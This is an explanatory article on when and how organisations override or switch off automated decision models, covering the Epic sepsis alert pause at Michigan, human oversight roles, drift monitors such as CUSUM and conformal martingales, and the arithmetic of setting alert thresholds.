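# Overriding or switching off an automated model when an alert fires

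## What does it mean to override a model or switch it off?

A decision model is software, often machine-learned, that makes or shapes decisions, such as which patient a nurse checks next or when a car brakes. Organisations that rely on these models usually keep a way to override or deactivate them when they go wrong. Overriding a model means rejecting or replacing one of its outputs while the model stays in service. Deactivating it means taking it out of use, temporarily or permanently. Both are of little use without a way to detect the fault, typically an alert, and a fallback to use instead, such as a person, a simpler rule, a backup system or a safe stop.

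In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a news item from the university's medical centre, Karandeep Singh, the head of the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains the score as the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. The hospital had set its alert threshold, the score above which an alert fires, at 6. That spring nurses reported a volume of alerts that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

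In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured how much alerts had increased at Michigan and elsewhere. They used the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

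| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Alerts rose as a share of patients partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective operations, and the people who stayed at home were in general less ill than those in the beds. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the old 953 alerts a day would come to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, from the model flagging COVID-19 as bacterial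 sepsis, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot show whether it had become worse.

Singh had already co-signed a letter that gave a firmer explanation. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the pause to drift (which they call dataset shift), a change in the data, or in the relation between data and outcomes, that makes a model less reliable. They say the pandemic had altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alerts were spurious. They may well be right, and Singh chaired the committee that made the decision. But the count of 410 extra alerts doesn't show whether the patients had sepsis. The hospital didn't have to settle that question before acting, because even accurate alerts disrupt care when there are too few staff to answer them,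 as Wong and colleagues point out.

### Alerts about patients and alerts about the model

The Michigan case is a little confusing because it involved two kinds of alert. The model produced alerts that a patient might have sepsis, and the nurses' reports that it was firing too often were alerts about the model itself. A monitor is a separate check on a model's inputs, outputs, explanations or results for signs of failure, and in Michigan the nursing staff were the monitor.

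An automatic monitor could have used the share of patients with an alert as a signal. In the 24-hospital figures, that share had reached 15% by the week that began 14 days after the first case, when the raw count of alerts was still within 10% of its old level. A monitor that tracked only the count would have lagged behind one that tracked the share. Someone would have had to choose an alert threshold for either monitor.

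Distinguishing the two kinds of alert matters because the same rise can call for opposite responses. If more patients have sepsis, the ward needs more staff and the alerts are worth answering. If the model has drifted, the ward may need the alerts to stop. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, would help to tell these situations apart, but calculating it requires finding out afterwards which patients had sepsis.

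A nurse who checks on a patient after a sepsis alert, judges that the patient has no sepsis and takes no further action has overridden one output. Later alerts will fire as before. The override is corrective if the output was wrong, meaning the patient did not have sepsis. Otherwise, the nurse has dismissed a correct warning.

The person who overrides a model's output is usually not the one who decides whether to withdraw the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes who does what with a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong output changes the report for that patient. Deactivation can be partial. A governance committee, looking at the pattern across many patients, may limit the tool to certain groups, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

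Overriding takes more work as alerts increase, because someone has to look at a patient for every alert that is rejected. The hospitals in the 24-hospital study were producing well over a thousand alerts a day. Switching the model off ends that work but also ends every correct alert. How much is lost depends on what replaces the model. While Michigan's alerts were paused, staff had to notice sepsis without the model's help. A hospital could also go back to the simple clinical rules that came before such models.

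Some systems have a kill switch, a prepared control that immediately deactivates a model or blocks its actions. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, combines such a switch with a human expert who can approve or override single decisions. It also includes a fallback that returns the system to its state before the decision, which can undo a choice of navigation route but not a drug that a nurse has already given.

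Michigan's deactivation was temporary, although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee chose to "decommission" the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers Michigan and three other health systems as they moved to a second version, which was more accurate than the first at every site. All four used the original for live alerts until the change, and Michigan's data on the new version begin only in November 2024. Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently, side by side, before anyone acted on the new one. They could not because the health systems depended on the models for clinical care, which suggests that switching the alerts off had become harder than it was in April 2020.

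### The chain of steps and the time it has

Several steps lie between a fault and a working fallback. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), two engineers who design chemical plants, divide an operator's response to an alarm into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. For a decision model, it helps to separate the monitor's detection of the fault from the alert that reaches a person, and to add the fallback at the end. The steps are then detect, alert, understand, decide, act and fall back.

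Any step between detecting a problem and shutting a system down can fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, a level sensor failed, so no alarm sounded as a tank filled. An independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

Even when every link holds, the chain protects anyone only if it is fast enough:

*t*(detect) + *t*(alert) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(fall back) < *T*

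Here *T* is the time from the start of the fault to the harm. Akintoye and Harrow show how to estimate how much of it remains once an alarm sounds, by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the value that endangers the equipment by the speed at which the value is moving. In one plant they modelled, gas normally left a compressor at 62°C, the alarm was set at 80°C and the design limit was 120°C. The industry guideline they follow recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. With a gap of 40 degrees, the operator would have 20 minutes only if the temperature rose by no more than 2 degrees a minute. They simulated this fault and two others, found that all three left far less time than the recommended minimum, and concluded that an alarm to an operator could not count as a layer of protection there. A lower alarm setting would give the operator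 some more time but cause more false alarms.

The sepsis model left much more time to act. A single patient can come to harm within hours, which is why the score looks six hours ahead. For the model as a whole, harm built up over days or weeks. The share of patients with alerts crept up over a month, and each day's delay in pausing the model meant another day of excess alerts for the nurses. There was time for complaints from the wards to reach a committee and for the committee to discuss them.

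In a car, *T* can be a few seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from the automation in non-urgent situations. At 120 km/h a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and more than 850 in the longer. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains how the car safety standard ISO 26262 treats faults in the vehicle's own electronics. The time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. This sum leaves out time for understanding and deciding because no person has to do either.

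### Approving and supervising

How much response time matters depends on what happens while a person is still deciding. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. The gate must approve each output before it takes effect (engineers often say that this person is "in the loop"). The switch supervises a system that acts by default, and may step in to stop or change what it does ("on the loop"). A well-known scale of automation treats these as neighbouring steps, where at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change of kind, and the time condition supports them, because a slow gate holds the decision up, so any harm comes from the delay, while a slow switch lets the decision through.

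The same person can be both a gate and a switch. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate, but picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch. When the car brakes in an emergency, the driver is neither, because the manoeuvre is over before anyone could correct it. A person can only adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. With the Michigan model, clinicians decided on treatment, which made them a gate. The alerts went out unless the hospital's committee stopped them, which made the committee a switch.

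People can become inattentive whether they approve each decision or supervise the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Supervision is faster but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when there is evidence against it, underlies both problems. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of mammography, where overreliance on a computer aid made radiologists worse at detecting disease. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a right to intervene doesn't help if the person overseeing the system has stopped paying attention.

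### What an explanation can do

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output, such as how much weight each input carried. It can support an override by helping a person judge a single output or by feeding an automatic monitor.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for judgement with inspections for lead hazards in homes. Suppose that 5% of homes have a hazard and that a model is right about 30% of the homes it picks. Inspectors who follow the model will find about six times as many hazards as they would by visiting homes at random, but about seven in ten of the homes they visit will have no hazard. If an explanation showed that the model had picked a home for reasons that seem unrelated to lead, an inspector might override it and visit another. The paper proposes this as a goal for explanations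 but does not test whether inspectors can do it.

Explanations can also reveal a fault in the whole model. For example, they might show a developer that a model predicting which police officers are at risk of misconduct relies on the final ruling in a case, which is not known until long after the prediction. That would be a reason to withdraw and repair the model, because overriding individual outputs would not fix the error.

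Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied the other use with records from an emergency department in Southampton, England. They trained a model on 40,309 pre-pandemic visits to predict whether a patient would be admitted, then ran it on later visits, up to the end of April 2020. For every prediction they computed SHAP values, which divide the prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. They scaled these values into weights that added up to one for each visit, so that the weights would not grow simply because a larger share of patients was being admitted. Then they tracked each input's average weight from week to week.

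The weights shifted around the start of the pandemic. How a patient arrived and how fast the patient was breathing counted for more, and the number of existing illnesses counted for less. The model's accuracy had not measurably fallen in those first weeks of March 2020. Over the whole pandemic period it fell slightly, with the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one dropping from 0.856 to 0.826. A monitor that tracked explanations might therefore have raised an alert before one that tracked errors. But the study used past records, so nobody had to decide at the time what to do about such an alert.

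The decision would not have been easy, because the weight of breathing rate had also peaked in December 2019, perhaps from seasonal flu. An alert on that curve could have fired in an ordinary winter with nothing wrong with the model. Duckworth and colleagues suggest using the same curve as an early sign of respiratory illness in the community, in which case an alert would be about illness rather than the model.

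## How can a monitor tell that a model is failing?

The best evidence that a decision model is failing is a rise in its errors, and counting errors requires knowing what happened in each case. A hospital that predicts how long operations will take can check its predictions the same day. Sepsis predictions are harder to check. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, identified sepsis cases at two German hospitals from the diagnosis codes at discharge. These codes do not show when the illness began, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert had come before or after it. Sometimes the records cannot show whether an alert was correct. If a nurse treats a patient early because of an alert and sepsis does not develop, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

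Most monitors therefore track something that is available sooner, such as the model's inputs, its outputs (for example, the share of patients with an alert), its confidence in each output, or its explanations. A monitor can also count overrides, which are useful because a person has looked at each case. But staff who have stopped checking a model don't override it, so a low override rate can mean either a good model or inattentive staff.

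A change in one of these signals doesn't always mean that decisions are getting worse. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records and ran them on later ones, up to 2021. The models ranked patients by risk about as well in every year. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, shifted for sepsis and delirium, so a calibration monitor could have fired. Yet the estimated net benefit of acting on the predictions did not differ significantly between years. The researchers also found no surge in alerts during the pandemic, whereas Michigan did have one.

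Real deterioration can also be hard to see. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. They found a drop of 0.090 in the probability that the model ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who would not. Among 100 patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case than before. Ward staff are unlikely to notice that, so a monitor has to add up small pieces of evidence.

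### Adding up small errors

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a control chart that dates from 1954 and does exactly this. It keeps a running total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the error rate in the latest batch of decisions, and *k* is an allowance set a little above the normal error rate. The alarm sounds when the total *S* reaches the threshold *h*. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, *k* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.5. A normal batch lowers *S* by 0.05, but *S* cannot go below zero, so a long run of normal batches doesn't delay a later alarm. If errors rise to 25%, each batch adds 0.10. Starting from zero, *S* reaches 0.5 at the fifth batch and the alarm sounds.

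The total can rise by chance even if the error rate stays at 10%. In batches of 20 decisions, that rate gives two errors on average, but about 13% of batches will have four or more, and each of those pushes the total up. The table shows how long the chart takes to detect a rise to 25%, if every batch has exactly that rate, and how often it would raise a false alarm at 10%, if errors are independent.

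| *k* | *h* | Batches until the alarm at 25% errors | Average batches between false alarms at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 5 | about 26,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 3 | about 760 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 4 | about 70 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 10 | over a million |

Lowering the threshold *h* to 0.3 detects a failure two batches sooner but makes false alarms more than 30 times as frequent. Setting *k* at the normal error rate is worse, because the total then has no tendency to fall and can reach the threshold by chance. Raising *k* doubles the delay and raises the level of error that the chart ignores. Even with *k* at 0.15, the total will tend to keep falling if the model's error rate settles at 14%, though the model is making 40% more mistakes than before.

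A system that processes one batch a day takes about 70 years to get through 26,000 batches, while a system that processes one every ten seconds takes three days.

The same arithmetic works for any signal, such as the share of patients with an alert.

### Checking constantly without constant false alarms

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. The problem is worse with ordinary statistical tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day on fresh data, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks.

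Sequential tests can check for a change after every new case and still limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm. They measure the evidence as the fortune of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets before each new case that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, shows that the fortune then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. A monitor that fires when the fortune reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

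A conformal test martingale constructs such bets with very few assumptions about the data. The monitor gives each case a score, such as the model's uncertainty, and ranks it against the scores of earlier cases. The rank *p* runs from 0 to 1 and, if nothing has changed, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Each case multiplies the fortune by 1 + *η*(*p* − ½), where *η* is the size of the bet. If *η* is 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the fortune by 1.4, and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine ranks of 0.9 in a row would raise the fortune from 1 to just over 20 and set off the alarm.

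This kind of monitor has two problems. If it adds new cases to the pool that it ranks against, the changed cases soon look normal and the evidence stops accumulating. A fixed reference set avoids this, but it is only a sample, so the monitor has to deduct a small amount from each bet to allow for sampling error. The deductions cause the second problem, because a gambler who keeps betting through a long quiet period loses money and has to win it back after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a method that splits the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. One of them starts just after the change, whenever it comes, and so has no earlier losses to win back.

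One test used an image classifier that saw 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones, with 1,000 clean images as the reference set. The new monitor needed a median of 51 corrupted images to raise the alarm, while the earlier method with a fixed reference set needed 245. Within 100 images, the new monitor had detected 82% of the changes and the two older methods had detected none. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The guarantee holds only if the reference set is representative, and there is a small, calculable chance that it isn't.

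Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms must require stronger evidence as time passes. The longer a model works well before it starts failing, the longer the monitor takes to detect the failure, though this delay grows only logarithmically. A CUSUM chart's worst-case delay doesn't grow this way, because the chart is allowed to raise a false alarm eventually. For a model that someone checks every week, it may be worth accepting an occasional false alarm to detect real failures sooner.

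Not every monitor of this family has a proven limit on false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a conformal martingale to classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It reuses one frozen reference set without proving that the limit still holds, and instead measures false alarms on 50 streams of unchanged data. That is a fairly weak check, since even zero false alarms on 50 streams would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

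All these tests detect a change, which may be harmless. *WATCH* (2025) describes a version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises alarms only for harmful changes. It also helps diagnose the cause by distinguishing a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes from inputs too unlike the old data for the model to adapt to. A change in that relation is harder to monitor because it can't be detected without outcomes.

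### Flagging one unfamiliar case

A monitor of the whole stream doesn't help with the first strange case, and that case may matter a great deal to the patient. Some models can decline to give an output for such a case. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels these cases "indeterminate".

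COMPOSER has three parts. The first compresses a patient's measurements, and the times at which staff took them, into a short list of numbers that depends less on which measurements are missing. The second compares this list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the new case isn't similar enough to the stored cases, the model returns "indeterminate" and stops. Otherwise the third part calculates a risk score. Like the martingales, the comparison ranks new cases against known ones, but it produces a result for each patient rather than a running total.

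Researchers developed the model at one US hospital and tested it on past records of 515,720 patients from that hospital and another. Across more than 6 million prediction windows, it returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of windows without sepsis and 8% of windows with it. It gave at least one alert in time for more than 90% of sepsis patients, and returned "indeterminate" for every window in a median of 1.1% of them.

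In the second hospital's intensive-care unit, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In intensive care at the first hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's sepsis model.

The reported 85% fall in false alarms is hard to reconcile with the positive predictive value in the second hospital's intensive-care unit, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. It should have risen much more if correct alerts held steady. Either correct alerts fell almost as steeply or the two measures count alerts differently, and a hospital would want to know which before relying on the 85%.

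It is also unclear what a nurse should do with an indeterminate patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sorting the cases, so that missing data, for instance, might prompt more laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases and reviewing the model when it rises, which would turn a flag about single patients into an alert about the model.

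Detecting unfamiliar cases does not always reveal a model's errors. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used the internal values of two driving models to measure how unusual each moment of driving was compared with the training data. LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, tended to produce worse maps at unusual moments. For VAD, which plans the car's path, unusualness was hardly better than chance at identifying bad plans. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to validate the flags for unfamiliar cases as well as the model, and to decide in advance what the system does when it abstains.

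### Watching the explanations

Duckworth and colleagues tracked how much weight each input carried in a model's predictions. An older method divides up the model's errors instead. Lundberg and colleagues set it out in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). Here the SHAP values divide not the prediction but the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction turned out to be:

loss = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

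*φ*₀ is an average starting value, and each of the other terms is the contribution of one input. A negative term means the input made the prediction better, and a positive term means the input made it worse. Plotting one input's term over time shows when that input stops helping.

One study tested a monitor that plots whether each input is helping or hurting a model's accuracy. The model predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, and the data covered 147,000 procedures over four years. The researchers trained the model on the first year and ran it on the other three as if it were in service. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, because those rooms handled only a small fraction of the operations. The plot for room 6 did, showing that input switch from helping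 accuracy to hurting it at that point. Monitoring the inputs alone would also have missed the swap if the two rooms were equally busy.

The plots also showed two faults that nobody had planted. A broken link in the record system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures at one hospital, which appeared as a spike in the loss from that input. The other fault was true drift in an input that marked a heart procedure, ablation for atrial fibrillation. New catheters and specialised staff had shortened the procedure, so the input became steadily less useful and eventually made predictions worse.

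This convincingly shows that total error can hide a fault, but it is not yet a working monitor, because people read the plots afterwards, with no alert threshold and no count of false alarms. The model had 2,185 inputs, so testing each one at a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 109 false alarms per round. The method also needs outcomes. That is no obstacle for operating times, but for sepsis, waiting for outcomes brings back the delay that monitoring explanations would ideally avoid. Duckworth and colleagues' version needs no outcomes, but it can't tell a harmful shift in the weights from a harmless one.

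A monitor for a self-driving car has to raise an alert before the failure happens. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tries to predict when a model that drives from camera images is about to steer a simulated car off the road at 30 mph. For each image, it computes an attention map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering. In normal driving the map tends to light up along the edges of the lane, and before a failure it often spreads into the background. ThirdEye turns each map into a single score. The best-performing version scored how much the map changed from one image to the next and took the highest score in each second. The researchers set the alert threshold so that about 5% of the scores from normal driving would exceed it.

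The monitor was tested on 349 failures. About a third came from snow, rain, fog or darkness, and the rest from copies of the driving model that had been deliberately damaged, for example by training on wrong labels. It was compared with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that checks only whether the camera images look unusual. The table gives averages for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures caught | ThirdEye: positive predictive value | SelfOracle: failures caught | SelfOracle: positive predictive value |
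|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Damaged driving model | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| All | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle in catching failures was largest when the fault was in the model. This is expected, since the camera images then look normal and give SelfOracle little sign of a problem. In milder weather, SelfOracle caught slightly more failures than ThirdEye.

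False alarms are a serious problem for ThirdEye. More than half of its alerts in difficult conditions were wrong, and in normal driving a 5% false alarm rate on one-second windows works out to about three false alerts a minute. Stocco and colleagues also chose the best of six versions using the same failures they report results on, which probably makes the figures look slightly better than they should. The monitor needs a lot of computation, because it makes 20 noisy copies of every camera image and averages the resulting maps. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) questions whether computing such maps while driving is practical.

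### Do explanations add anything?

An explanation of this kind is calculated from the model and its inputs, so in principle a good enough monitor could work out the same information without it. The explanation can still be useful if it puts that information in a form that a simple monitor can use. The fair test is therefore whether a monitor with explanations beats one that has all the other information. ThirdEye was compared with a monitor that used only the camera images. That monitor lacked the car's speed and steering commands, which might reveal a faulty model that swerves.

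The 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues comes closest to a fair test, although it concerns a model's internal numbers rather than explanations. For VAD, they counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the path a human driver took over the next three seconds. A monitor of the internal numbers ranked a failed plan as riskier than a sound one 86.8% of the time. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path did so 92.4% of the time, and adding the internal numbers did not help (91.7%). For LaneSegNet, the internal monitor scored 78.0% and the one that used only the model's outputs scored 82.5%.

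A monitor that uses the planned path may have an unfair advantage when the path defines the failure. Another test therefore had the monitors predict whether the planned path would touch the edge of the road when the human driver's did not, and neither monitor had the map. The monitor that used the planned path again scored higher, with 81.8% against 78.0%.

On a broader measure of failure that included collisions, the internal monitor scored 84.4%. It beat a monitor with only the car's motion and the command (75.3%) and one with only the planned path and the command (81.5%), but scored below one with all three (90.0%). If the researchers had compared it only with the two weaker monitors, they would have concluded that looking inside the model was worthwhile.

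This counts against explanation-based monitors but doesn't rule them out. The study tested fairly simple monitors on recorded drives with two models, and most of the failures it examined came from working models in difficult conditions. ThirdEye's best results came from damaged models, which the study did not include.

*EvoEye* (2026) also gets good results without explanations. Its monitor tracks signals from all the modules of Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, in simulated highway and urban traffic. With a 5% target for false positives, it caught 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous moments than the best rival on highways and 29.8 points more in urban traffic. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on highways and 2.8 seconds in urban traffic. The monitor added only 2.49 milliseconds of computing time.

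The case for using explanations is stronger for locating a fault. The hospital would have had to search 2,185 inputs for the cause if it had only had an alarm on the operating-room model's total error. The loss plots pointed to a room label, an anaesthesia field and one heart procedure, although staff still had to find out what had gone wrong with each.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can misdescribe the model. Yousef and colleagues warn pathologists that heatmaps can help in reviewing errors but don't prove that a model is valid or reliably show how it works. *Explainable AI for Trees* illustrates the problem with the Saabas method, an older way of explaining decision trees. Two simple models predict illness from fever and cough. Cough has more effect in the second model, but the Saabas method assigns it less importance there. A monitor that used this method to compare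 a model before and after an update could report that cough had become less important when it had become more important.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to an automatic monitor. ThirdEye's maps don't have to show accurately why the car steers as it does, as long as they look different before a failure. If the maps change for reasons unrelated to the driving, the monitor gives false alarms. If the model fails while its maps still look normal, the driver gets no warning. A poorly trained model is also a bad starting point, because the monitor is trained on the model's maps from normal driving, and those maps are less meaningful.

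Comparing the monitor's alerts with real failures would reveal both faults, but this again requires waiting for outcomes. A second monitor on the outputs could give an earlier sign, because if the two disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong.

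## Where should the alert threshold be set?

Lowering an alert threshold catches more problems but also causes more false alarms. Choosing a threshold requires knowing how common the problems are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how people behave after many false alarms, which is the hardest to measure. Some of the best data come from hospitals and are mostly about patient alerts, but the arithmetic is the same for alerts about a model.

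### Why alerts about rare problems are mostly false

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alert, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that do not. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% monitors 1,000 patients for a complication. If 5% of them develop it, the model catches 40 of those 50 patients and misses 10. It also raises false alerts for 95 of the other 950. This means 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 30%. If only 1% develop the complication, there are 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% are correct.

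| Patients with the complication | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The model is equally good in every row. An alert always multiplies the odds of a complication by eight (80% divided by 10%), but if the odds were very small before the alert, they are still small after it. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how many are worth answering. When the complication rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of alerts drops only from 135 to 107, while the share worth answering falls to a quarter of what it was.

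Base rates are far lower in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where analysts watch for intrusions. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts concerned real attacks. Suppose a second model filtered those alerts with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of a million alerts, 100 would concern real attacks, and the filter would pass on 99 of them along with 9,999 false alerts. Analysts would have about a hundredth as many alerts to review, but only about 1% of those would be real.

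### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

How many false alerts are too many depends on what they cost compared with a miss. Let *p* be the probability that a given case is real, *C*(miss) the cost of missing a real case and *C*(false) the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss), and alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false). Alerting is better when

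(1 − *p*) × *C*(false) < *p* × *C*(miss)

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(miss))

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold depends only on this ratio.

The 0.1 threshold is the lowest probability at which a case still deserves an alert. It is easily confused with the positive predictive value, which is the share of all alerts that are correct. Most alerts will be for cases above the threshold, so the positive predictive value should be higher than 10%. If it is only 10%, the hospital is alerting too often for a ratio of nine to one.

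A false alarm counts here as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9. Among the 1,000 patients at 5% prevalence, having no alerts would lead to 50 misses, or 450 units of harm, while the model's 10 misses and 95 false alarms add up to 185. At 1% prevalence, the total would be 90 units without alerts and 117 with the model, so the hospital would be better off without the model unless it raised the threshold.

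Decision curve analysis repeats this comparison across a range of assumptions about how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The model was worth using only at low threshold probabilities, where a false alarm is considered much less harmful than a miss.

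The rule requires *p* to be a real probability, but a score of 60 from the second version does not mean a 60% risk. In the 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore catch a very different share of its cases.

Also, *C*(miss) should include only harm that the alert could have prevented. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a sepsis alert adds nothing, however accurate it is.

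### How the Epic sepsis model measures up

The first version of the Epic model did badly when researchers at Michigan tested it on hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, at the threshold of 6 that the hospital was using when the pandemic began. Dutta and colleagues recount that its sensitivity was 33%, so it failed to flag two out of three patients with sepsis in time. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to look into about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom staff had not treated promptly anyway.

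The second version of the sepsis model is better, but most of its alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems. The positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. Depending on the site, the typical warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Those figures count each hospital stay once, which makes the model look more accurate than it is in use, because it calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can fire repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference at three hospitals around Boston, where the model was running without showing its scores to staff. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point.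 Counted by hospital stay, 14.5% of alerts were right, or about six false alerts for each true one. They then counted hourly, taking the highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began within the next eight. By that count, 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. It may somewhat understate the model's performance, because hospitals often mute repeated alerts, and the health system, Tufts, had not tuned the model to its own patients as the four systems in the larger study had.

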